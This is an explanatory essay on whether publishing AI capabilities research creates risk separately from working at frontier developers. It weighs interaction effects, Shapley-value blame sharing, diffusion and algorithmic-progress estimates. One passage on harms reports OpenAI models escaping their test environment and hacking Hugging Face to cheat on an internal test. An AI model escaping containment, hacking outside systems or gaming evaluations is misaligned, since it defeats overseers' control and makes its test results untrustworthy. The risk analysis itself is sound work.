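# Whether publishing capabilities research creates safety risks separately from employment at AI developers

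## Background: what safety researchers do at AI developers and what they publish

AI safety researchers try to reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Many work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe sometimes demand that these researchers not work for frontier developers and not publish results that make models more capable. Yoshua Bengio (2026) made the first demand of the companies' staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The second follows from Nate Soares's broader plea, in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, to stop advancing the frontier at all.

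A person can meet either demand while breaking the other, as Bengio did for decades. He is a professor at the University of Montreal, and his research on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's models, made him the most cited computer scientist of all time, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). He did that work as an academic and published it openly, and he now writes that it helped lead to the present danger. Asking him to quit a frontier developer would have changed nothing, because he didn't work at one.

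In the opposite case, an engineer at Anthropic might spend her days trying to make an unreleased model misbehave and share her findings only with colleagues. Outside laboratories would learn no methods from her, but she would still be lending her skills to a company that trains frontier models, which is what Bengio objects to.

### Capabilities research, safety research and work that is both

Capabilities research is work whose main aim or effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Safety research is work whose main aim is to reduce the harm AI systems could do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sorts safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring work helps people notice misuse or hidden behaviour in a model. Alignment work targets a model's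 own dangerous tendencies, such as dishonesty or power-seeking. Systemic safety work addresses risks from a model's surroundings, such as people who want to use AI maliciously. Safety staff at AI developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, train it to refuse harmful requests, build filters around it and investigate incidents afterwards.

The two definitions overlap, because a paper can aim at safety but mainly increase capability. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, by making its confidence match its accuracy, or by making it more honest. Greater accuracy is a capability gain even if the researcher was aiming at safety. They call such a side effect a capabilities externality. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Developers train models on broad data to make them more capable,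 and this also makes them more robust.

Some safety researchers acknowledge in print that their work may also advance capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) concerns reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict what human judges will approve of and is then used to score another model's outputs during training. The researchers wanted to improve safety, but in an appendix on the balance between safety and capabilities they concede that better reward modelling may also strengthen the most advanced systems and so hasten the risks they worry about.

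Researchers can partly measure how often safety work has this side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask them to report a method's effect on general ability alongside its effect on safety. They show that some methods improve anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, with hardly any gain in a model's overall accuracy, even though the two tend to rise together. A paper's label is a much worse guide to whether the work also advances capabilities. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), people tend to count research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capability advances in safety terms.

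This matters for the second demand. Soares addresses people who advance capabilities on purpose and exempts those who regret doing so as a side effect of alignment research. But a competitor who adopts a useful training method benefits just as much whether or not its inventor regretted advancing capabilities.

### How models improve, and what a paper can pass on

A modern AI model is a network of artificial neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists computing power, data and better methods as the inputs that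 drive progress in the most advanced AI.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Better methods also let a model reach a given performance with less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this improvement, known as algorithmic progress, at two to six times a year. At three times a year, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. These gains multiply with growth in computing power, so five times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, does the work of fifteen times the computing power under last year's methods. Some new methods also improve performance, such as training models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

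A paper can give readers a method at almost no cost, along with some knowledge about data, such as how to filter it, or the dataset itself if it is released. It does not give them computing power, so how much they gain depends on how much of that they already have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all leading models now use. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both bring greater gains at larger scale, and both were published by Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. A very small number of papers may therefore have contributed much of the progress, with the greatest benefit going to readers with the most computing power. Even so, *Is there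 "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the performance of frontier models to computing power.

Diffusion is the spread of a method or capability from the developer that had it first to others. Published papers are one route. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them, and developers can release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. A rival can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it helps developers that are behind but cannot by itself advance the state of the art.

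### Who publishes

Most AI papers come from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Among those with a known affiliation, academia produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and non-profits 4.6%. Companies produce a larger share of the research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models relevant here, than of AI research as a whole. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) credits 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 papers to 163 industry institutions, and no single university published as many as Google or Microsoft.

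*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, splitting the credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations. The universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers drew 119,845 citations against 78,858. OpenAI averaged 278 citations over 64 papers, and its average would be much higher if the dataset included the roughly 13,000 citations of its best-known paper on training models with human feedback. These counts show that a frontier developer's results have a much larger audience than the average university paper, but citations measure attention rather than gains in capability, so they can't be used to judge a paper's risk.

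About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety work is on alignment and testing, and Strauss and colleagues count fine-tuning and training from human feedback as alignment. Both methods can make a model more useful as well as better behaved. The safety research that outsiders read most therefore comes partly from an area where work is likely to improve capabilities as a side effect.

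Non-profit groups publish too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists about 400 research questions, many of them about how governments could halt dangerous AI development. These seem unlikely to help anyone train a better model. METR evaluates how safe companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) said he was going there next. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that he founded LawZero to put safety ahead of commercial pressure. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero is a harder case because it plans to build its own AI systems and so will have methods to publish or withhold, though nobody who joins it is working for a frontier developer.

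### How much the leading developers disclose in 2026

The leading developers now say little about how they build their models. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came out without their training code and four with open-source code; in 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their largest recent models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the most opaque areas, according to the ComplexDiscovery article *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14.

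These measures track what companies disclose about particular models, but a company can hide the size of its model while publishing a useful training trick. Paper counts measure published research more directly. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in public research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Commercial secrecy also affects safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses possible motives for developers to withhold safety findings, including reputation. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety") that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a say over what outside evaluators publish.

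Frontier laboratories publish their full recipes much less than they did in 2020, though they still release some information about their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's progress in pre-training and called for common limits across the industry, according to Freedom Bunker, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control It* (2026).

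### The harms at issue

Critics of both practices worry that dangerous systems will arrive before the safeguards for them. Barnett and Scher think that if developers soon build AI far more capable than any human, people will by default lose control of it, because nobody has a robust way to steer such a system. If capabilities arrive a year sooner and safety research does not speed up to match, researchers have a year less to develop safeguards. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities for a true loss of control. In July, as Freedom Bunker recounts, a group of OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. The incident was a step closer to the catastrophe that Barnett and Scher describe, although people regained control.

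Malicious or less careful actors could also catch up. A frontier developer can filter requests and watch for misuse, but someone who reproduces its model does not have to do either. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio acknowledges that openly released models speed up safety research, including his own group's, but warns that a bad actor can remove their protections with a little editing or further training. A published method helps such actors less than a released model does, because they still have to obtain the chips to train a model.

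Benton writes that competition between developers pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Governments reason similarly. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country could not pause because China would not. The race and the spread of capabilities intensify each other, and a leader with a rival close behind has less time for testing.

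People who doubt these harms will think it matters little where a safety researcher works or what they publish. Such doubts are common, and more so in universities. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone at a frontier company took seriously the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, while academics were more sceptical. Each group had explanations for the other's view. Some said that believers choose to join the companies and that the companies want to impress investors, while others attributed the academics' doubt to academic culture. It has since become harder to doubt that AI can help to build AI, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios. This does not show that the result will be catastrophic, however. Strauss and colleagues think attention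 to speculative future dangers has drawn research away from harms that deployed systems already cause, in medicine and finance for example, and they criticise developers for publishing too little.

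## Separating the effect of employment from the effect of publication

A safety researcher can work at a frontier developer, publish capabilities results, do both, or do neither, and there are real people in all four groups. An evaluator at METR who publishes test results but no training methods does neither. An Anthropic engineer who shares her findings only with colleagues works at a developer without publishing. A professor who posts a cheaper way to train models publishes without working at a developer, as Bengio did for decades.

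Some people both work at AI developers and publish capabilities research. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. The team published its techniques and training data recipes because earlier published work had not produced competitive results. The team was not doing safety research, but a safety researcher at OpenAI who publishes a better way to train models from human feedback is also both working at a developer and publishing capabilities research.

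### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether publishing creates risks "separately" from employment may want to know whether a paper does harm when its author doesn't work at an AI developer, whether it adds harm when its author does, or which of the two practices does more harm. These questions can have different answers. For example, a professor's paper might do real damage, while an employee's paper adds little because rivals would soon have learned the method from her former colleagues.

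Arguments against employment at AI developers often sound like arguments against publication. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against doing such research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. One of its points is that findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire researchers who hear of them to build those capabilities. This point concerns the spread of information within the company, so it applies even to researchers who never publish. Some of its other points also don't depend on publication, such as that engineers scale up models faster than anyone can invent ways to contain them, or that alignment techniques help companies turn models into products. Even if all these points are right, they don't settle whether publishing is harmful.

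Let E be 1 if the researcher works at a frontier developer and 0 if not, and let P be 1 if she publishes capabilities results and 0 if not. Then y(E,P) is the expected (probability-weighted average) number of days by which dangerous capabilities arrive earlier than if she did neither. A negative value means she delays them. The comparison allows for what other people would have done, so if an equally good candidate would have taken her job and done the same work, y(1,0) is close to zero.

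Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Does not publish | Publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Works elsewhere | y(0,0) = 0 | y(0,1) = 0.3 |
| Works at a frontier developer | y(1,0) = 0.5 | y(1,1) = 1.5 |

These numbers are almost certainly too large for an ordinary researcher. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next model delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A single person who brought those capabilities forward by a day and a half would cancel at least half of that delay. The argument below depends only on the proportions between the numbers.

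In the example, publishing results in a loss of 0.3 days if the author doesn't work at a developer. If she does, the loss is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 day, more than three times as much. Employment at a developer results in a loss of 0.5 days if she doesn't publish and 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 days if she does.

### Why the two effects may not simply add up

If employment and publication acted independently, a researcher who did both would bring dangerous capabilities forward by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 days. The table has 1.5. The difference is the interaction:

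y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses lung cancer in workers. The risk was 0.12% for those who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those who only worked with asbestos, and 4.51% for those who did both. By the same formula, the interaction is 3.01 percentage points, about two thirds of the extra risk for workers with both exposures.

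Whether two exposures appear to interact can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences in risk or as ratios, a distinction made in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers. Smoking alone multiplied the workers' risk by about 8 and asbestos alone by about 5.6, which would give a factor of 44 if the effects multiplied. The actual factor was 38, so the combined effect was far larger than the sum of the separate effects but slightly smaller than their product. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) recounts the argument that people making decisions should use differences when the harm or benefit of a decision depends on how many cases it causes or prevents. A researcher who wants to know how many days are lost because of her choices should also use differences.

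There are two main reasons to expect employment and publication together to add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. First, staff at a frontier developer have the computing power to test an idea at scale before they write it up, so their papers can spare readers failed attempts. An academic's paper often describes a method that worked on a small model and may fail on a large one, and readers have to use their own computing power to find out. Second, the most important innovations of recent years bring their greatest gains at large scale, and a university group may lack the computing power to see those gains at all.

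The employer's name also helps a paper's methods get used. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes work at a frontier laboratory as arguably more prestigious than ever, and the laboratory's papers presumably gain some of that prestige. An engineer choosing which of fifty new methods to try will probably start with the one from OpenAI. The high citation counts of OpenAI's papers fit this explanation, though they would also be high if the papers were better.

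But the interaction could also be negative. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that if safety work done at a laboratory can advance capabilities, the laboratory will use it to do so. In that case the author's employer benefits whether or not she publishes, and her paper helps only its rivals, whereas a professor's paper helps every developer, including the leader. If y(1,1) were 0.6 instead of 1.5, the interaction would be −0.2, and an employee's paper would add only 0.1 days, against 0.3 for the professor's. Reasoning alone can't settle which of these forces is stronger.

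### Dividing the blame

Under the original numbers, a researcher who works at a developer and publishes has brought dangerous capabilities forward by 1.5 days. How much of that is due to her job and how much to her papers?

Estimating the two effects by removing the job and the papers in turn counts their interaction twice. Removing the job eliminates 1.2 days and removing the papers eliminates 1.0, which adds up to 2.2 days, more than the total. *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates the same problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, whose gifts together do 15 units of good. Each gift is useless without the other, so each donor can claim all 15 units.

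The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the causes could arrive. If the job comes first, it accounts for 0.5 days and the papers for the remaining 1.0. If the papers come first, they account for 0.3 and the job for 1.2. The averages are:

Employment: (0.5 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.85

Publication: (0.3 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.65

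These do add up to 1.5. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) uses a classical theorem that gives the same answer more simply, which is that each cause gets its separate effect plus an equal share of the interaction. Half of the 0.7 interaction is 0.35, so employment gets 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 and publication gets 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions Jansma lists. The shares must add up to the total. A cause that never makes a difference must get nothing. Two causes that make the same difference in every situation must get equal shares. When an outcome is the sum of two others, each cause's share must be the sum of its shares in those two.

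The argument for 0.85 and 0.65 depends on its conditions, which are open to dispute. The third condition requires the interaction to be divided equally, and someone may have a reason to divide it differently. A critic could argue that the employee knew exactly what her company's computing power had added to her result and published anyway, so all 0.7 days of the interaction should be assigned to publication. Publication would then account for 1.0 and employment for 0.5, which reverses the ranking. Similar choices arise in assigning responsibility for disease. Luo and colleagues divide responsibility equally wherever both causes were active, which assigns 52% of a doubly exposed worker's cancer to smoking and 46% to asbestos. But in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* the UK Supreme Court placed full responsibility for a case of mesothelioma on asbestos at work, although that exposure had raised the risk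 only about 18% above the background level.

*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) therefore recommends reporting a range for each cause, from its separate effect alone to its separate effect plus the whole interaction. In the example, the interaction is 0.7 days, so employment accounts for between 0.5 and 1.2 days and publication for between 0.3 and 1.0. These ranges overlap for most of their length. If the interaction were only 0.02 days, they would be so narrow that the choice of rule for dividing it would hardly matter. Better data would not narrow the ranges, since the example already assumes that all four values are known exactly.

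People can decide what to do without dividing the blame. Weitze advises them to compare their options directly when they can. The researcher who does both would save 1.0 day by no longer publishing, 1.2 days by moving to a university and publishing as before, and 1.5 days by giving up both. Neither 0.85 nor 0.65 measures the effect of any of these choices. If she keeps only one practice, the relevant figures are 0.5 days for employment without publishing and 0.3 days for publishing from outside, so on these numbers publishing from outside does less harm.

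Weitze also allows the first cause to change the second, which matters here because a job often determines what a person may publish. If the professor joins a company that forbids her to publish, she goes from 0.3 to 0.5 days, an increase of only 0.2. A student who would have published nothing, and who joins a team that publishes everything, goes from 0 to 1.5. Each increase is the right figure for a person deciding whether to accept the offer, but it isn't the effect of employment alone, because publication changes too.

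### What counts as publishing

So far P has been either 0 or 1, but actual disclosure comes in degrees. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break a release down into what is released, when, and to whom. They point out that ordinary papers are seldom fully open even now, since few researchers always publish a system that others can run, and many leave out models, data or code needed for straightforward replication.

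Two questions help with the hard cases. The first is whether anyone outside the author's employer learns something they could use to build a more capable model. The second is whether they would still have learned it if the author had done the same job but kept her result inside the company. If the answer to both is yes, the harm should be attributed to employment.

A product launch shows competitors that something is possible, which can help them decide where to spend their money even if they don't know the method. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 is the best-known example. Companies launch products whether or not their staff write papers, so an employee who helped build one contributed to this effect through her job. The same is true of what an employee remembers when she leaves for another company, since she knows it only because she worked at the first one.

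A talk counts as publication if it explains a method. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious uses. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists a conference talk, a guest lecture at Berkeley and a podcast in which its staff discussed the model. Listeners could not have obtained GPT-2 from these talks, but they could have picked up ideas for building something like it, depending on how much of the method the speakers explained.

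Released model weights can do more harm than a paper, and they are harder to classify as an effect of publication or of employment. A university group that posts the weights of its own model is clearly publishing. At a company, executives usually decide whether to release the weights. An engineer with no say in that decision has contributed through her work on the model, even though the company as a whole has published it.

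Sharing a paper with a few trusted groups has an effect somewhere between withholding it and publishing it openly, and the number of readers is a poor predictor of how large that effect is. Three rival developers may speed up capabilities progress almost as much as open publication would, because they have most of the computing power needed to use the method. Sharing the paper with twenty evaluators who never train models may not speed up progress at all.

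*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety studies, so that others can check the evidence without everyone gaining the capability. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted replicators who agree to confidentiality. At another, they immediately announce that a result exists and explain why they are restricting it, then release the material when the risk has fallen or safeguards are ready. The announcement creates a risk of its own if it reveals that something surprising works, just as a product launch does.

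### What a count of days leaves out

The notation is seriously limited because y(E,P) measures only when dangerous capabilities first arrive. It leaves out the benefit when a safety researcher makes a model less dangerous without changing its release date, and the harm from developers who reach those capabilities second.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a more efficient method. Developers can get more performance for the same investment, and more of them can afford any given level of performance. The biggest investor usually reaches a new capability first. Further gains in efficiency then let a developer with a moderate budget reach it too, but by then the biggest investor has more advanced capabilities.

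Now suppose the leader has been using a method privately for a year when an academic rediscovers and publishes it. The first dangerous system arrives on the same day as before, so y(0,1) is zero, because the leader gains nothing, but followers gain a great deal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts leading American companies only a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If the paper cut a follower's lag from 270 days to 240, governments and companies would have a month less to prepare for a second developer with the same capability and perhaps weaker safeguards, and the leader would have a month less for testing before it lost its lead. Anthropic seems to take this kind of loss seriously, because it is moving more of its research into secure computing environments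 to protect its algorithmic secrets.

An analyst could fill in the four boxes again with how many days sooner followers catch up, and the results might look quite different. An employee who publishes nothing and speeds up the leader lengthens the followers' lag, so her entry would be negative. A paper that contains nothing new to the leader shortens the lag. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about which practice is worse. Someone who mainly fears that the leader will lose control of its own system could judge employment worse, while someone who mainly fears misuse by less careful developers could judge publication worse. A longer lag also has drawbacks. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting research can give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

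## How a published capabilities result can raise risk

Some people think a researcher should keep a capabilities result private even if she has never worked for a frontier developer. Their argument has five premises:

1. The result is new, and it works.
2. Others would not soon have found it.
3. Developers notice the paper and use the method.
4. Faster or more widespread capabilities make a catastrophe more likely.
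5. The paper's benefit to safety does not outweigh this harm.

None of these premises depends on who employs the author, so the argument applies to a professor as much as to an engineer at OpenAI. Any of the premises can be false for a given paper. If the first three each held for one paper in five, independently, only one paper in 125 would speed anyone up. But that paper could still do a lot of damage, and its author may not know that her paper is the exception.

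### Who asks researchers not to publish

Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares (2022), in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, would like developers to pause capabilities work until people understand alignment better. Failing that, they want developers to stop publishing it, and not even to announce that something is possible. They accept that unpublished work still brings dangerous AI closer, because information leaks out over time, but they think it may do so "a lot less" than published work. They also think each organisation that stops publishing does some good, even if no others follow.

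They address this to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and to Google Brain and FAIR, which were then research groups at Google and Meta. They think OpenAI's effect on the world is bad overall, and that nearly all of that effect comes from its capabilities work and the sharing of that work. On this view, a company that did the same research privately would still do harm, but less.

In 2023, Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities, whether or not they publish the results. The request exempts alignment researchers who advance capabilities only as a side effect they regret. One objection was that nearly everyone who reads such an appeal will consider themselves exempt. Soares conceded that some people will rationalise their work this way, but replied that plenty of others advance capabilities openly and for its own sake, and that it is worth asking them to stop.

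Leake (2024) argues in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that nearly any idea about AI could be dangerous to spread, because the people trying to build superintelligence far outnumber those trying to align it and have far more resources. She concludes that useful knowledge mostly helps the larger group, so even safety research should be shared only among researchers who trust one another.

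### Whether the result works, and how soon others would find it

Most papers don't advance capabilities much. Replies to Leake's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI researchers already have more ideas than they can test, but don't know which ones work. For example, researchers put years of clever work into Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their parameters, and much of it did little to make models more capable.

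This argument is a good defence of speculative papers but a poor one of well-tested papers, because an author who shows that her method helps at each of several model sizes has given other developers the knowledge they lacked. A few papers may also account for most of the progress, so a researcher whose first five papers did no harm has learned little about whether her sixth will.

If the method does work, someone else may be about to find it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, defends that research partly by saying that others would have done it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this kind of defence. It compares research to a market, which becomes efficient only when many well-informed people compete in it. It argues that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning,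 and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so good ideas could go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. After it became widely known, developers began training models to reason this way.

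Conjecture was probably right about the years before ChatGPT, but its argument has become weaker since. Developers now compete fiercely, and AI systems help them build and test ideas. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 finding that the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. A team that can try more ideas each month will probably find any particular one sooner, although writing code is not the same as having ideas. Publishing a method therefore adds less when more researchers and AI agents are already looking for it.

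### Whether anyone uses it

A paper that nobody reads is harmless, and the median paper gets few citations, many from people who have not read all of it. Practitioners usually wait for an impressive demonstration or a famous name before they try a theoretical idea, because turning one into a working method can take months and they know that most fail. A safety researcher who writes theory and builds no demonstrations might conclude that she can publish freely.

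An author who relies on obscurity to keep a capabilities result from being used overlooks the people most likely to use it. Someone trying to invent the successor to today's models searches obscure papers for the missing idea without waiting for a demonstration, and can recognise it when he finds it. An AI system can also read every paper on a subject, including those no human would get round to. A paper that nobody reads doesn't help safety either, so the author has to hope that alignment researchers will find her work and capabilities researchers won't.

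Obscurity does reduce the expected harm from most papers. It offers the least protection to the widely cited papers of frontier developers.

### What a 5% gain is worth

Suppose a paper describes a training method that makes computing power go 5% further, so that 100 chips do what used to take 105. If better methods multiply efficiency by g each year, then the gain, measured in days of algorithmic progress, is

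365 × ln(1.05) / ln(g)

At threefold progress a year, the field would normally take about 16 days (365 × 0.0488 / 1.0986) to improve its methods by as much.

But dangerous capabilities would arrive fewer than 16 days sooner, because developers are also adding computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, as it has in the largest training runs, the combined growth is fifteenfold. Replacing g with 15 gives 6.6 days.

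Developers may not get the full benefit. Perhaps half of the gain overlaps with tricks the leading developer already uses, which would leave a gain of 3.3 days.

If another group would have published the same method six months later, the paper puts developers ahead only for those six months. It brings a dangerous capability forward only if that capability was going to arrive during that time. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the chance is one in ten and the expected loss is 0.33 days. For someone who is sure it will arrive within a year, the chance is one in two and the expected loss is 1.6 days. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have more reason to object to a paper, even if they agree with others about how good the method is and how soon another group would have found it.

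The threefold growth rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, which range from just under threefold to fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models rather than training them, so the estimates agree less than they seem to. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table applies the formula to his range.

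| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of a 5% gain, in days of algorithmic progress | Days sooner that capabilities arrive, if computing power also grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 | 7.7 |
| 3 times | 16 | 6.6 |
| 10 times | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 50 times | 4.6 | 3.2 |

A fixed gain amounts to fewer days when everything else is improving faster. Under Ho's best guess, the 16 days fall to about eight. The last column varies much less than the growth rates, so uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters less here than uncertainty about uptake and rediscovery.

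MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, but it tracks the least computing power any developer has needed to reach a given level of capability, including levels that others passed long ago. This rate is more relevant to followers than to the leader. At 60 times a year, a 5% gain equals about four days of catch-up progress.

Ho also thinks much of the measured progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms. The example treats the 5% as fixed, but a method whose gains grow with scale could save 5% in an academic's small experiment and far more at a frontier developer.

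### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture thinks calculations like this one miss the main danger. It argues that progress is roughly exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a small early push can have large effects later. Its hypothetical graph shows two rising curves. One starts slightly ahead of the other, and the faster one reaches a lethal level of capability much sooner.

A one-off efficiency gain brings every later point on an exponential curve forward by the same amount of time. If every model from now on is 5% more efficient and growth is fifteenfold a year, the developer reaches any given level 6.6 days sooner, whether that level is one year away or ten. The absolute gap between the curves with and without the gain still widens every year.

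The gap in time widens only if the paper increases the growth rate itself. If it attracts enough researchers or investment to make all progress 1% faster, a capability that was five years away would arrive 18 days sooner, compared with 6.6 days sooner for a 5% gain that everyone uses at once. Conjecture's argument is therefore strong against papers that open a new field or speed up research, but weak against the typical training trick.

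Defenders of publication reply that there are too few safety researchers to speed up AI progress much. In one estimate from the forum debates, a tenth of all AI researchers work on safety and take no care about side effects, yet they speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even the same number of extra people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. Over five years, a 1% speedup brings progress forward by at most 18 days, or about 26 minutes per researcher if there are, say, 1,000 safety researchers.

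The 1% estimate already covers all alignment researchers combined, so it accounts for Conjecture's warning that small accelerations would quickly add up if every researcher excused one. To show that the estimate is too low, critics need to explain why safety researchers would contribute more than their numbers suggest. They could point to a single influential method, and training from human feedback is the usual example. Some also count safety-minded people's role in founding frontier developers. That role may well have mattered more than all their papers, but it involved starting and staffing companies, which withholding papers would not have prevented.

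Secrecy can also slow safety research. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. Capabilities work would then grow by less than 10% if every safety researcher switched to it. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved their productivity, safety research would take five years to make the progress it could have made in two and a half.

If silence from safety researchers gains 18 extra days over five years, it is worthwhile only if it slows safety research by less than about 1%. Leake's proposal would almost certainly slow it by more than that, since researchers could no longer build on the work of people they don't know. Bensinger and Soares's proposal is much easier to defend, because it asks developers to withhold capabilities results, and safety researchers can do without most of those.

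### Whether faster progress is dangerous

Even if the method works and developers use it, someone could welcome the result because it prevents a worse surprise later. Conjecture quotes Christiano's version of this argument, which concerns an overhang, the gap between what people have got AI systems to do and what those systems could already do. If researchers avoid a useful technique, people underestimate the systems for longer. When somebody does apply the technique, capabilities jump, and governments and safety researchers have less time to react than they would if capabilities rose gradually.

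Conjecture answers that closing an overhang is hardly different from discovering new capabilities. Each newly discovered technique goes into the next generation of models, which start from a higher level. Nobody has a theory for determining which capabilities are safe in which model, so each advance carries some risk of catastrophe.

Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different kinds of papers. A paper that shows what an existing model can do alerts people to a danger that was already there and that they would otherwise have missed. A paper on a cheaper way to train the next model gives little warning about the current one. Christiano's argument also assumes that someone would close the gap later anyway. If alignment researchers would use the intervening years well, a sudden jump in ten years could be safer than a gradual rise that starts now.

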